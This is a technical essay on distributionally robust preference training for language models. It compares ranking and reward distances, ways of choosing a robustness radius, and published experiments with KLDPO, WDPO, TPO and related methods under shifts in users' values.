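Scores carry an arbitrary scale, and rankings avoid it. The classic distance between two rankings, which John Kemeny and Laurie Snell introduced, counts the pairs of options that the rankings order differently. Equivalently, it is the number of swaps of neighbours needed to turn one into the other. Starting from A > B > C:

- B > A > C is 1 swap away
- A > C > B is also 1 swap away
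- C > B > A is 3 swaps away, the maximum

Changing A > B > C to B > A > C or to A > C > B counts as an equally small change, although only the first gives the person a new favourite. Gleave and colleagues point out that an agent that has learned A > C > B from someone who prefers A > B > C will behave perfectly as long as A is available, but will choose C, the person's worst option, if A becomes unavailable.

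Reward-model benchmarks use a version of swap distance. According to Razin and colleagues, the usual measure is accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. If a benchmark covers every pair once and there are no ties, the swap distance divided by the number of pairs is the share ranked incorrectly, which is one minus accuracy.

Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A Class of Dissimilarity Semimetrics for Preference Relations*, base the distance on choices instead. Their main example compares the choices that two rankings would lead to from every possible menu of options. A disagreement about the favourite affects many menus, because the favourite is chosen whenever it is available, while a disagreement about the order of the last two options affects only the menu that contains just those two.

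With four options the two distances can disagree. Suppose the nominal ranking is A > B > C > D.

| Alternative ranking | Pairs ordered differently, out of 6 | Menus with a different choice, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| B > A > C > D | 1 | 4 |
| A > C > D > B | 2 | 3 |

The first alternative is closer by swap distance, but the second is closer by menus. An accuracy benchmark would score a reward model with the first ranking at 83% and one with the second at 67%, even though only the second ranking puts the right option first.

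Either count could serve as the ground cost in a Wasserstein set. With swap distance and a radius of 0.1, 10% of people could move to the first alternative or 5% to the second. If the developer uses menus instead and scales the distance so that the first alternative is still at distance 1, the second is at distance 0.75, and about 13% of people could move to it.

Neither count is right for every chatbot. If the model can always write all four answers, only the favourite matters, and the second alternative leaves nobody worse off. But Zhang and colleagues found that models often fail to write some of the answers people want. The order of the remaining answers then matters. A developer would need to know which sets of answers are actually available to users before choosing a count.

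*Generalized Distances between Rankings* (Kumar and Vassilvitskii, 2010) adds weights to the swap count. Swaps near the top can count for more than swaps near the bottom, some options can matter more than others, and swaps of similar options can count for less. This last weighting plays the same role for rankings as the ground cost does for records. If a developer judges duty to parents and a religious adviser to be 0.2 apart, then A > B > D > C is 0.2 from the nominal ranking, while A > C > B > D is still a full swap away. The weights make this judgement explicit, but someone still has to choose them.

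These distances are harder to apply to preference datasets, because a typical record compares only two answers. The developer has to infer each person's full ranking with a model such as Bradley–Terry, and that inference can be fragile.

### When preferences are nearly certain

Under Bradley–Terry, the comparison between two answers follows from how each compares with a third, since the score gaps add up. In terms of odds,

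odds(A beats C) = odds(A beats B) × odds(B beats C)

*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that a preference model's predictions become very sensitive to changes in other preferences when some of those preferences are close to 0% or 100%. The model calculates the odds that A beats C by multiplying the odds that A beats B by the odds that B beats C. In the paper's example, relabeled here, B beats C 2% of the time, which gives odds of 0.0204. If A beats B 98.01% of the time, the odds that A beats C are about 49 × 0.0204, or 1, so the model predicts an even split. If A beats B 99.99% of the time, the odds are 9,999 × 0.0204, or about 204, so the model predicts that A wins 99.5% of the time. (The paper prints 0.96, but its formula gives 0.995.) Changing how often A beats B by about two percentage points therefore changes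 the prediction for A against C by almost fifty.

The same change can therefore be small as a distance between records and large as a distance between rewards. Those two percentage points are a small change in total variation, but they widen the gap between A's and B's scores from 3.9 to 9.2. Near an even split, two percentage points would change the gap by less than 0.1.

Conversely, the same change in score can allow very different changes in the population. If the gap between two answers' scores changes by 0.5, an evenly divided public can move to 62% on either side. When 98.9% prefer A to C, as in the original example, the same change lets the minority grow only from 1.1% to 1.8%. The gap would have to narrow by 2.4 for the minority to reach 11%. An ℓp ball around the scores therefore gives small minorities the least room to grow, as does the label set in DPO-PRO.

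Xu and Kankanhalli tested whether the sensitivity carries over to a trained language model. They generated preferences about dogs, cats and birds in which the first animal beat the second in 99% of records, varied how often the second beat the third, and left out all comparisons between the first and third. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with DPO and asked it 200 times whether it preferred the first animal or the third. The model's preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively minor changes in the data. Some swings did not occur where the theory predicted, and Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that the model's existing biases and difficulties in training may be the reason. The experiment makes the concern credible for DPO, though its data, which covered three animals in a stock sentence, were much simpler than advice about ageing parents.

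Xu and Kankanhalli describe a trade-off between representing very strong preferences faithfully and keeping the model robust. Methods like TPO, which cap the model's confidence in each label, favour robustness. Another option is to ask people to rank three or more answers at a time. They prove that this makes the corresponding preference model less sensitive, but the data is more expensive.

### A distance from the graph of comparisons

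Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, let the data determine the distance between rewards. For each prompt they draw a graph in which the answers are points, and the link between answers i and j has a weight Nᵢⱼ, the number of times annotators compared them. If v is the difference between two reward vectors, the squared distance is

Σ Nᵢⱼ (vᵢ − vⱼ)², summed over all pairs

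This distance treats adding the same amount to every score as no change, which avoids the first problem with raw differences. It also treats a change as large when there is a lot of evidence against it. Suppose annotators compared A with B 100 times, B with C 4 times, and never compared A with C. Widening the gap between A and B by one point is then a distance of 10, while raising C by one point relative to the other two is a distance of 2.

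The method works against the people who want C, because Ahmed and colleagues maximise the worst-case score instead of minimising the worst-case regret. C's score is easier to move, so the set includes values far above and far below the estimate, and the worst case for a model that gives C is the low end. Each answer's score therefore drops by a penalty that depends on how well comparisons connect it to the rest. With a radius of 1, the penalty is 0.18 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.33 for C. The penalty multiplies an answer's probability in the trained model by e^(−penalty/β), so at a β of 0.1, C becomes about a fifth as likely relative to A as it was before.

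This is sensible when the worry is that an untested answer might be harmful, but it further disadvantages a minority whose preferred answer annotators seldom saw. A regret objective over the same set would also count the possibility that C is better than estimated, and could push the model toward C. So the objective determines what it means for a low distance to protect against a change.

The distance also needs more comparisons than most datasets contain. With one pair per prompt, the graph has only two points and one link. Ahmed and colleagues replace the graph in their language model test with a score based on the model's own margin between the two answers. The theorem behind the set requires a connected graph, so it gives no radius for an answer like D that nobody compared with any other.

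Even for a connected graph, the theorem's radius depends on how strong preferences can be. It contains the factor 1/γ, where γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the gaps that the scores allow. γ is 0.105 if scores can range from −1 to 1 and 0.018 if they can range from −2 to 2, so the radius has to be about six times as large in the second case to give the same guarantee.

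## How large the set is: sampling error and real differences in values

The examples so far have mostly used an arbitrary radius of 0.1. A developer who has to justify a radius could be worried about sampling error, since the views of the people in the data differ a little by chance from those of the population they came from. The developer could also be worried that the model's users come from a different population with different values. Collecting more data from the original population reduces the sampling error but not the difference between the two populations.

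### Radii for sampling error

Suppose that the 1,000 people in the four-answer example are a random sample. For f-divergences, Jin and colleagues give a standard statistical rule:

ρ = f″(1) · χ² / (2n)

Here n is the number of records, and χ² is the 95% quantile of the chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, where m is the number of kinds of record. When n is large, the set contains the true distribution about 95% of the time. For KL, f″(1) is 1, and the data contain three kinds of record, so the quantile is 5.99 and the radius is 0.003. This rule does not work for total variation, because its f has a kink at 1.

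For Wasserstein sets, the usual argument asks how far a sample is likely to be from its population. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, review several answers. If there are finitely many kinds of record and no change between them costs more than B, a radius of

ρ = B · √( 2 log(1/α) / n )

is large enough with probability 1 − α. The table applies both rules at 95%, with a ground cost of 1 for every change, and assumes that the shares in the data stay the same as the sample grows.

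| People asked | KL radius | C can reach | Wasserstein radius | C can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 1.9% | 0.077 | 8.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.00003 | 1.1% | 0.0077 | 1.8% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0000003 | 1.0% | 0.00077 | 1.1% |

Setting the size is harder for text. For continuous data in d dimensions, with d above 2, the general Wasserstein radius shrinks only as n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as much data. That is 1,024 times as much in ten dimensions, and embeddings have hundreds or thousands. The formula also contains unknown constants. KL does even worse, because a KL set around a sample never contains a continuous true distribution, as *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) points out. Preference text is close to this case, because nearly every record is unique and the next user will probably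 write something that isn't in the data.

Requiring the set to contain the true distribution may be too strict. *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (2021) calls the resulting radius pessimistic because this requirement ignores the loss. *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (Blanchet, Kang and Murthy, 2016) requires only that the set contain some distribution for which the truly best parameters would be optimal.

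Estimating an average under squared loss shows how much smaller the set can be. The best estimate for any distribution is its mean, so the set only needs to contain one distribution with the true mean. Shifting every data point by the gap between the sample mean and the true mean produces such a distribution. The radius therefore doesn't need to be larger than that gap, which shrinks as 1/√n in any number of dimensions.

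Chen and Paschalidis turn the method into a procedure for logistic regression. DPO is a form of logistic regression in the simplified class of models that Xu and colleagues analyse, so a developer could adapt the procedure. But it assigns an infinite ground cost to changing a label, which excludes the shifts in preference that matter most here.

### A difference that more data does not shrink

None of these rules uses any information about the users. If 11% of users want duty to parents first (C), compared with 1% in the data, their preferences are at a KL divergence of 0.17 from the data, nearly 60 times the radius for 1,000 people. Asking a million people makes the radius a thousand times smaller but doesn't reduce this divergence.

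Under the Wasserstein rule, a larger survey can remove a population's protection. When the survey grows from 500 to 1,000 people, the radius falls from 0.109 to 0.077, and the set no longer includes the population in which 11% want C.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, note that most existing guarantees need the radius to vanish as the sample grows. In their view this makes DRO a remedy for overfitting, not for shifts of any real size. They derive a bound that treats the two separately:

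excess loss for the users ≤ L · (distance from the users to the nearest distribution in the set) + penalty(ρ) + terms that do not depend on ρ

The excess loss is measured against the best model for those users, and L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with distance. The penalty is the gap between worst-case and average loss for the best model for the source population. If the users are at a distance of 0.1, enlarging the set reduces the first term until the radius reaches 0.1. Enlarging it further only increases the penalty. The penalty can grow as fast as the first term falls, in which case the bound gives no reason to prefer any robustness.

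A good radius depends on how much the users' preferences differ from those in the original data. A developer can't learn this from the original data, but can by asking some of the users. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses extra data from the target population to calibrate the set, and the radius can shrink as those data accumulate. Estimating the difference between populations becomes an ordinary sampling problem. This works only for users the developer has identified and can reach, and only until their values change.

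### Why a shrinking radius suits WDPO's gradient penalty

Xu and colleagues designed WDPO for differences between populations, but they justify its gradient penalty with a theorem for radii of order 1/√n, the size appropriate to sampling error. At such radii, the penalised loss differs from the true worst case by order 1/n.

The four-answer example shows why the theorem needs a small radius. At order 2, with the original ground costs and a radius of 0.1, up to 4% of people can switch from the person's own wishes (A) to C, which raises the worst-case loss by 0.12. That share is proportional to ρ², so with a radius of 0.01 it falls to 0.04%, and the increase in loss is 100 times smaller. The gain from small steps along the gradient is proportional to ρ, so it is only ten times smaller. As the radius shrinks, changes of mind therefore add less and less to the loss compared with slight perturbations,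 and the adversary needs little information beyond the gradient. But WDPO is supposed to handle larger shifts, such as a tenth of the population switching from A to C.

*Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017), an early version of the work that Xu and colleagues rely on, also bounds the error at a fixed radius. If the gradient changes by at most H per unit of distance, the error at order 2 is at most Hρ². If the loss is flat around every record but climbs from 0.1 at A to 3 at C, which is 0.5 away, then H is at least 23, and the bound at a radius of 0.1 is at least 0.23. The penalty is zero here, so it misses the whole increase of 0.12. *Nash Equilibria, Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) gives an upper bound on the worst case that adds a term for how quickly the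 gradient can change, but WDPO has no such term.

Gao and colleagues also prove an exact equivalence for linear classifiers, assuming the labels are certain. Their example is image datasets with correct labels, and they say the equivalence fails if labels are uncertain. In preference data, people disagree about the labels.

This undermines the claim that WDPO's penalty computes the worst case over population shifts of a fixed size. It doesn't affect the theorems about how much data robust training needs, which concern the exact problem and hold at any fixed radius, or KLDPO, which doesn't use the penalty. The penalty may still help in practice, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments, not from the equivalence.

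### How developers choose a value

Chen and Paschalidis report that practitioners usually tune the radius by cross-validation, training with several values and keeping the one that does best on records left out of training. To show what this method selects for, the next table compares the ordinary model from the example with an invented, more cautious one.

| Model | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C | Average if 1% want C | Average if 11% want C |
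|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Cautious | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

If the validation set comes from the same people as the training data, tuning selects the ordinary model, however different the users are. The cautious model is selected only if more than 9.4% of the validation records come from people who want C. So anyone who tunes a radius this way also chooses a shift when they choose the validation data. If those data do represent the users, there may be a case for including them in the training set.

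Xu and colleagues fix a temperature for KLDPO, so the implied radius changes during training. For WDPO they fix the weight on the gradient penalty, which in the theorem is the radius itself. They report results for several temperatures and weights but give no rule that links these values to an expected difference between populations.

The robust regret method of Wang and colleagues changes its budget deliberately. For each prompt, Wang and colleagues set

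δ = δ₀ + α · KL(π, π₀)

where π is the current model and π₀ the reference model. The idea is that the fitted reward function becomes less reliable as the model moves away from the answers it started with. An inequality supports this. For any λ above zero, the average error in the scores of the current model's answers is at most

(1/λ) · [ KL(π, π₀) + log( average over π₀ of e^(λ · error) ) ]

The second term depends only on the reference model, so Wang and colleagues treat it as a constant and vary the budget only with the first. To set the base δ₀, they generate answers to a small set of pilot prompts, score them with both the training reward model and a stronger one, and measure the disagreement. They tune α on validation prompts, again scored by the stronger model.

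This is a sensible way to track errors in a reward model, but it measures how far the language model has moved rather than how far the users' values are from the annotators'. If the users have very different values but the model has barely changed, the budget stays close to δ₀, which would reflect the users' values only if the stronger reward model did. A developer could replace the stronger model with scores from a sample of users, and δ₀ would then give some information about a real difference in values.

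### When a larger set stops helping

With so little information, a developer might choose a very large radius. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn warn that a set should be small enough to exclude "pathological distributions", which lead to overly conservative decisions. Deciding which distributions are pathological is itself a judgement. Chen and Paschalidis consider data in which a share q comes from an outlying distribution, and prove that the data are (1 − q)/q times as far from the outlying distribution as from the clean one. They suggest a radius between the two distances. If the ten people who want C are the outliers, the ratio is 99, and the suggested set includes a population without them but excludes one made up entirely of people like them, which is right if the ten misclicked.

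Large sets lead to so much hedging because the adversary can make any confident choice look bad. Take the ball of reward functions again, with fitted scores of 1 for A, 0.8 for the neutral survey (B) and 0 for C. Under the ℓ1 norm, a model that maximises its worst-case score maximises

average fitted score − δ · (probability of its most likely answer)

The penalty does not depend on which answer is most likely, and it can be reduced only by spreading probability more evenly. The regret criterion compares the model with the best alternative under the same scores, so the fitted ranking still matters. The table gives the best probabilities for A, B and C under each criterion.

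| Budget δ | Worst-case score | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 0.5 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 70%, 30%, 0% |
| 2 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 53%, 43%, 3% |
| 5 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 41%, 37%, 21% |

At a budget of 2, the worst-case-score model picks among the three answers at random, which makes it useless as an adviser. The regret model still mostly gives the two answers that people scored highly. This pattern fits the experiments of Wang and colleagues, where the worst-case-score version did worse than ordinary training. But the regret model's probabilities also approach an even split as the budget grows, so using regret only delays the problem. And people who want C would be better off with the random model, which gives them C a third of the time instead of 3%. Calling the worst-case-score model over-conservative therefore assumes that the fitted scores roughly match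 what users want.

### Fixing an acceptable loss instead of a radius

Robust satisficing, which Long and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a radius. The developer states an acceptable average loss τ, and training looks for the model with the smallest k such that

average loss under P ≤ τ + k · W(P, P₀), for every distribution P

The number k, the model's fragility, limits how fast the loss can rise above the target as users move away from the data. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) argues that many decision makers naturally think in terms of targets, such as keeping costs within a budget. A DPO loss can be read in a similar way. An average loss of 0.5 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the recorded choices is about 61%.

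This example reuses the ordinary and cautious models with the original ground costs. For simplicity, only A records can change, and only to B or C. A target of 0.3 rules out the cautious model because its loss on the data is 0.36. With a target of 0.5, both models qualify, and the method picks the cautious one because its fragility is 2.1, compared with 5.2 for the ordinary one. According to *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024), with enough data the chosen tolerance also controls how much the result's loss exceeds the best achievable loss.

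A developer can also look for the largest set that keeps the worst case acceptable. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) describes this way of rewriting robust problems. In the example, the worst-case loss stays at or below 0.5 up to a radius of 0.048 for the ordinary model and 0.058 for the cautious one. This means that 9.7% of the population could switch from A to C with the ordinary model, and 11.5% with the cautious one. These percentages are much easier to discuss with people outside the field than a radius is.

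Choosing a target is sometimes equivalent to choosing a radius. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) studies how a seller should set prices without knowing what buyers will pay. It finds that every radius has a revenue target with the same solution. But *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) constructs cases in which the satisficing solution is not optimal for any radius.

Li and colleagues find that distributionally robust optimization (DRO) does better than satisficing when the size of a shift is known but its direction is not. Satisficing can do better when the direction is known and the developer has badly underestimated the size. A company is closer to the second situation if it expects a larger share of its new users to put their parents first but has no idea how much larger.

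The formula includes the ground cost either way. Swapping the ground costs of changing A into B and A into C lowers the ordinary model's fragility at a target of 0.5 from 5.2 to 1.3, although the model and its users stay the same.

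## What the experiments show about which shifts are covered

A direct test of a robustness set would measure how far the test population is from the training data, using the distance measure that defines the set, and compare results inside and outside the radius. The papers that introduced KLDPO, WDPO, DRO-REBEL and TPO instead construct a shift, train several methods and report which one scores best. Readers have to work out from the experimental design whether the shift falls within the set, and often it does not.

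### From fear to anger

Xu and colleagues built their most controlled test from social-media posts that express an emotion. They trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, to score text from 0 to 1 for each of five emotions, and used these scores in place of people's preferences. They trained a second GPT-2 model to continue posts from their first four tokens and earn a high reward. During training, the reward for a text was 10% its anger score and 90% its fear score. At test time, they shifted the weight towards anger.

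Ordinary DPO does best near the training mix and gets much worse as anger gains weight. KLDPO and WDPO stay fairly level and beat DPO under the shift. The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't show how much repeated runs differ.

This test does change which texts are preferred, but the change is mild. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, the rewards of two texts differ by at most 1, so under the Bradley–Terry model the worse text still wins at least 27% of the time. For example, a purely angry text beats a purely fearful one in 31% of comparisons in training and in 73% when only anger counts. That shift has a KL divergence of 0.37, the largest that any pair of texts can give. In the four-answer example, a radius of 0.37 would let the share of people who want duty to parents first (C) grow only from 1% to 18%.

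So KLDPO starts with a large minority of records that favour anger and only has to raise their weight. Its success here is weak evidence about rare views, and no evidence about a view that is missing from the data, like the wish for a religious adviser (D). (This assumes random labels, as the paper's main text describes. The appendix can be read as saying that the text with the higher reward always wins.)

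WDPO's result is harder to attribute to its uncertainty set. As implemented, its adversary can't reverse a label, so the set does not include a population whose preference switches from fear to anger.

*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* repeats the emotion test with the three versions of DRO-REBEL, scoring each model on 64 held-out prompts. Scores for DPO and plain REBEL fall roughly linearly as the weight on anger rises. The Wasserstein and KL versions do better, and the chi-squared version is the most stable of all.

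Yet the switch to anger, on which DRO-REBEL does well, lies outside all three sets as the algorithms define them. Each record in DRO-REBEL consists of a prompt and two answers, and a fixed reward function supplies the difference in their rewards. The adversary can change the distribution of prompts and answers, but not the reward function. Reweighting might still help indirectly, by emphasising pairs that differ mainly in anger.

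The ranking of the three versions also doesn't isolate the effect of the distance, because the versions differ in how they approximate the worst case. The chi-squared version solves for the worst-case weights at a stated radius, the KL version fixes a temperature, and the Wasserstein version uses a gradient penalty. Chi-squared weights also grow in proportion to how far a record's loss exceeds a threshold, while KL weights grow exponentially with the loss. That difference alone may make chi-squared training steadier. To compare the distances, the researchers would have had to match the radii and solve each problem equally well.

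### Different measures of a good answer

Both papers also use ArmoRM, a model that scores answers on 19 qualities such as honesty and verbosity. Xu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on equal mixtures of two qualities, for example truthfulness and complexity, then scored its answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty and ArmoRM's overall score. KLDPO and WDPO beat DPO on all five measures for each of the three mixtures. The robust versions of REBEL gained further on measures that training had not used.

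These measures overlap a lot, since a correct and coherent answer is usually also helpful. Someone who cares most about correctness and someone who cares most about helpfulness will often choose the same answer, while people who want A and people who want C rarely will. The improvement on every measure is also a little suspicious. A robust method gives up some average performance on the training population to improve its worst case, so one would expect it to do worse somewhere.

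### Leaderboard scores

The largest numbers come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks. Xu and colleagues generated ten answers to each prompt in a public dataset, used ArmoRM to pick the best and worst, and trained on those pairs. The table gives the scores of the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | DPO | KLDPO, τ = 0.005 | KLDPO, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
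| MATH (competition problems) | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

These tasks have right answers. A mathematics problem has the same solution in Brazil as in France, so moving from the training data to the leaderboard changes the prompts but not anyone's values. A model could gain 13 points on IFEval and still give people who want C the same thing it gave them before.

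Ordinary DPO, the baseline, also appears to have damaged the models. It scored 0.08 on MATH with the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.03 with the larger one. Two more passes over the data lowered the larger model's IFEval score from 0.62 to 0.53. Jian and Yang trained the same 8-billion-parameter starting model with ordinary DPO and got 75.4% on IFEval and 19.5% on hard mathematics, close to what KLDPO achieved. The comparison is loose because they used different data and a higher learning rate. But they also used a β of 0.1 instead of 0.01, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, and trained for one pass instead of two. Much of KLDPO's advantage may come from avoiding harm that a gentler DPO run would also have avoided.

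Methods that treat minorities in opposite ways can both raise the average score on this leaderboard, so a higher average does not indicate which group a method protects. With the 1-billion-parameter model, KLDPO at its better setting raised the average of the six scores from 28.3% to 29.3%. In Jian and Yang's runs, Dr. DPO raised it from 28.3% to 29.0%. WDPO scored 28.0% in the same runs, slightly below DPO, although it had matched or beaten DPO in the experiments of Xu and colleagues.

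### Testing the parts of the set separately

TPO lets group shares, prompts and labels vary, and Jian and Yang tested each part on its own. They again used emotional posts and mixed anger with fear, but created three separate shifts:

- Group shift: they sorted the texts into six clusters, which made up between 3% and 40% of the training data and equal shares of the test data.
- Prompt shift: they replaced at most one word per prompt with a synonym.
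- Preference shift: they raised the weight on anger from 20% to 80%.

If each part of the set protected against its own kind of shift, the matching variant would do best in each column of the next table. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-cluster accuracy, in per cent, for the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B.

| Method | Group shift | Prompt shift | Preference shift |
|---|---|---|---|
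| DPO | 81.8 / 76.2 | 83.2 / 77.0 | 82.9 / 78.2 |
| WDPO | 82.7 / 78.9 | 85.1 / 82.2 | 84.0 / 81.5 |
| TPO, groups only | 83.0 / 76.8 | 83.5 / 78.3 | 82.3 / 79.2 |
| TPO, prompts only | 82.8 / 80.4 | 84.7 / 81.1 | 85.0 / 83.0 |
| TPO, labels only | 82.8 / 78.0 | 84.3 / 79.8 | 83.3 / 80.0 |
| TPO, all three | 84.6 / 81.7 | 85.5 / 82.6 | 85.4 / 82.3 |

The prompts-only variant beat the labels-only variant when preferences changed, by 85.0% to 83.3%. It also beat the groups-only variant on the worst cluster when group shares changed, by 80.4% to 76.8%, though worst-cluster performance is what group robustness should improve. WDPO, whose set covers neither shift, also beat the labels-only variant in the first comparison and the groups-only variant in the second.

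These gaps are only suggestive, because each figure averages three runs and the standard deviations for the worst-cluster comparison are 2.1 and 1.4 points. The pattern mostly disappears with a second model, Llama-3.2-1B. There, the prompts-only and labels-only variants scored within 0.1 points of each other under preference shift, and the groups-only variant and DPO both scored 83.4% on the worst cluster under group shift. WDPO beat DPO's average under every shift on Qwen but fell below it under every shift on Llama.

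Both the group shift and the preference shift fell outside TPO's set. The total variation distance between the training shares and equal shares is 0.32, and the largest group radius that Jian and Yang tried was 0.2. The largest label budget was also 0.2, which allows a 20% chance of reversal. In this benchmark the text with the higher reward always wins, so the label always reverses when the two mixtures disagree about a pair. The guarantee therefore does not apply to either result. Jian and Yang also chose the radii by accuracy on validation data with no shift.

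The preference shift also had surprisingly little effect. DPO's accuracy on Qwen fell from 86.9% without any shift to 82.9%, about the drop expected from reversing 5% of the labels at random. On Llama, the drop corresponds to reversing 2%. Moving most of the weight from fear to anger apparently left most comparisons unchanged, perhaps because the best and worst of eight generated texts differ in more than one emotion. Replacing one word in the prompt lowered DPO's accuracy on Qwen almost as much.

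### Regularisation as an explanation

Regularisation is any technique that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. It often improves results on new data of every kind, so it could explain why a method helps with shifts outside its set.

TPO's prompt adversary fits this explanation. At each update it takes a single step of 0.001 times the gradient away from the original prompt embedding. To a first approximation, training on the altered prompt adds a small penalty on the squared gradient. WDPO adds the same penalty, but TPO applies it only to the prompt. Jian and Yang also found that performance improves as the prompt radius grows from very small values and then soon levels off, which makes sense if a single step seldom reaches that radius. Beyond that point the radius has no effect, and the step size determines how robust the model becomes.

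If TPO works mainly as a regulariser, it should help even when nothing has shifted. The next table shows the full method's gain in average accuracy over DPO, in percentage points, for the four models tested. The last column averages the gains under each of the three shifts and under all three combined.

| Model | Gain without a shift | Average gain under a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 2.6 |
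| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | 5.2 |

On the two Llama models, TPO helps at least as much without a shift as with one, so most of the benefit there seems to come from better learning in general. The Qwen results are better evidence of robustness, because the gains mostly appear when the test data change. But they don't show that each part of the set protects against the shift it describes.

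Regularisation and robustness are compatible in theory, because robustness over a small Wasserstein set leads to a gradient penalty, which is a form of regularisation. Whether a different distance would have protected against a different shift remains an open question. On present evidence, I would guess that the named distance contributes less to the protection than the papers suggest, and that capping the model's confidence and limiting its sensitivity contribute more.

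### Two reward models that disagree

The experiment on robust regret comes closest to matching the shift to the set. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with one reward model and judged it with a larger one, which agreed with the first on 85.7% of answer pairs. They based the starting budget on the measured difference between the two reward models' scores, so the judge's scores should lie in or near the set. The table shows each method at its best point during training. Scores are improvements over the starting model, and KL measures how far the trained model has moved from it.

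| Method | Score from the judge | Score from the training reward model | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group relative policy optimisation | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Worst-case score (standard DRO) | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Robust regret, bonus for one answer | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Robust regret, smoothed, with a growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |

Group relative policy optimisation and PPO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms without a robustness set. The results average five runs.

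Standard DRO and robust regret received the same budget information and ended up about equally far from the starting model, so staying close to the start can't explain the gap between 0.79 and 1.43. The choice of criterion seems to matter, at least when the training reward model is mostly right.

Wang and colleagues measured distance with the ℓ1 norm throughout, and an ℓ∞ ball with half the budget would have produced the same regrets. The version of the robust method that gives its bonus to a single answer, as the exact ℓ1 adversary does, scored below both standard algorithms. The successful version spreads the bonus over several answers and enlarges the budget as the model changes. The judge was also used to tune the settings, so the robust methods' settings partly reflect the test. Both reward models are meant to predict the same kind of human preference, so their disagreement represents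 measurement error more than a change in values.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A researcher could test the distance directly by training two models on the same records, with the same algorithm and radius, but with different ground costs. The first model would have a low cost for changing A into C and a high cost for changing A into the neutral survey (B). The second would have these costs reversed. The researcher would then test both models on a population that has moved towards C and on one that has moved towards B.

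If the distance matters, each model should do better on the population that is nearby under its own costs. If the benefit comes from regularisation, swapping the costs should make little difference. Useful controls would be a model trained with randomly shuffled costs and ordinary DPO with early stopping and a well-chosen β. All the models should have about the same loss on unshifted data, so that no model does better just by being more cautious.

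WDPO's gradient penalty is unsuitable for this experiment because it never compares A with C. But if each prompt has four fixed answers, the exact adversary takes little compute, because it only has to check a few alternatives per record.

### Tests on human populations

No published test appears to build one of these distance-based sets from one human population's preferences and evaluate the model on another's. In the experiments above, classifiers or reward models supply the shifted preferences. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* comes closest, training on pairs that ArmoRM chose and testing on HH-RLHF, a public dataset with human labels. It counts a win when training has widened the model's margin in favour of the annotator's chosen answer, and it reports that DRO-REBEL beats earlier methods. But the prompts, answers and label source all change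 at once, so this result doesn't show which kind of shift the method handled.

The survey test by Ramesh and colleagues used answers from real populations, but each country was already a named group in training, so the test did not measure how the method performs on a country outside the data.

The five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues would suit such a test. A researcher could train on four countries, hold out the fifth, and calculate its distance from the rest under each candidate measure. If a measure is useful, the methods based on it should lose less on populations that are close by that measure than on those that are far away. If the countries are too similar for a clear result, the researcher could hold out people who usually choose traditional answers, then add them back a few at a time to see how many each method needs before it serves them well.

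## What research on adversarial examples learned about choosing a distance

In 2013, researchers found that they could make an image classifier fail by changing a picture so slightly that people saw no difference. They called such pictures adversarial examples. The standard defence is adversarial training, which has much in common with robust preference training. Researchers have been testing the distances used in adversarial training on people for years.

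For each image x with the correct label y, adversarial training considers every image x′ within a distance ε of x and trains on the one the classifier handles worst:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of loss(x′, y) over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

The distance d is usually an ℓp norm of the change in pixel values. Besides ℓ2 and ℓ∞, this research uses ℓ0, which counts how many pixels have changed. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.3 lets every pixel change by up to 0.3.

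The formula changes the image but keeps its label. This assumes that nothing inside the ball alters what the picture shows.

### The same problem in Wasserstein terms

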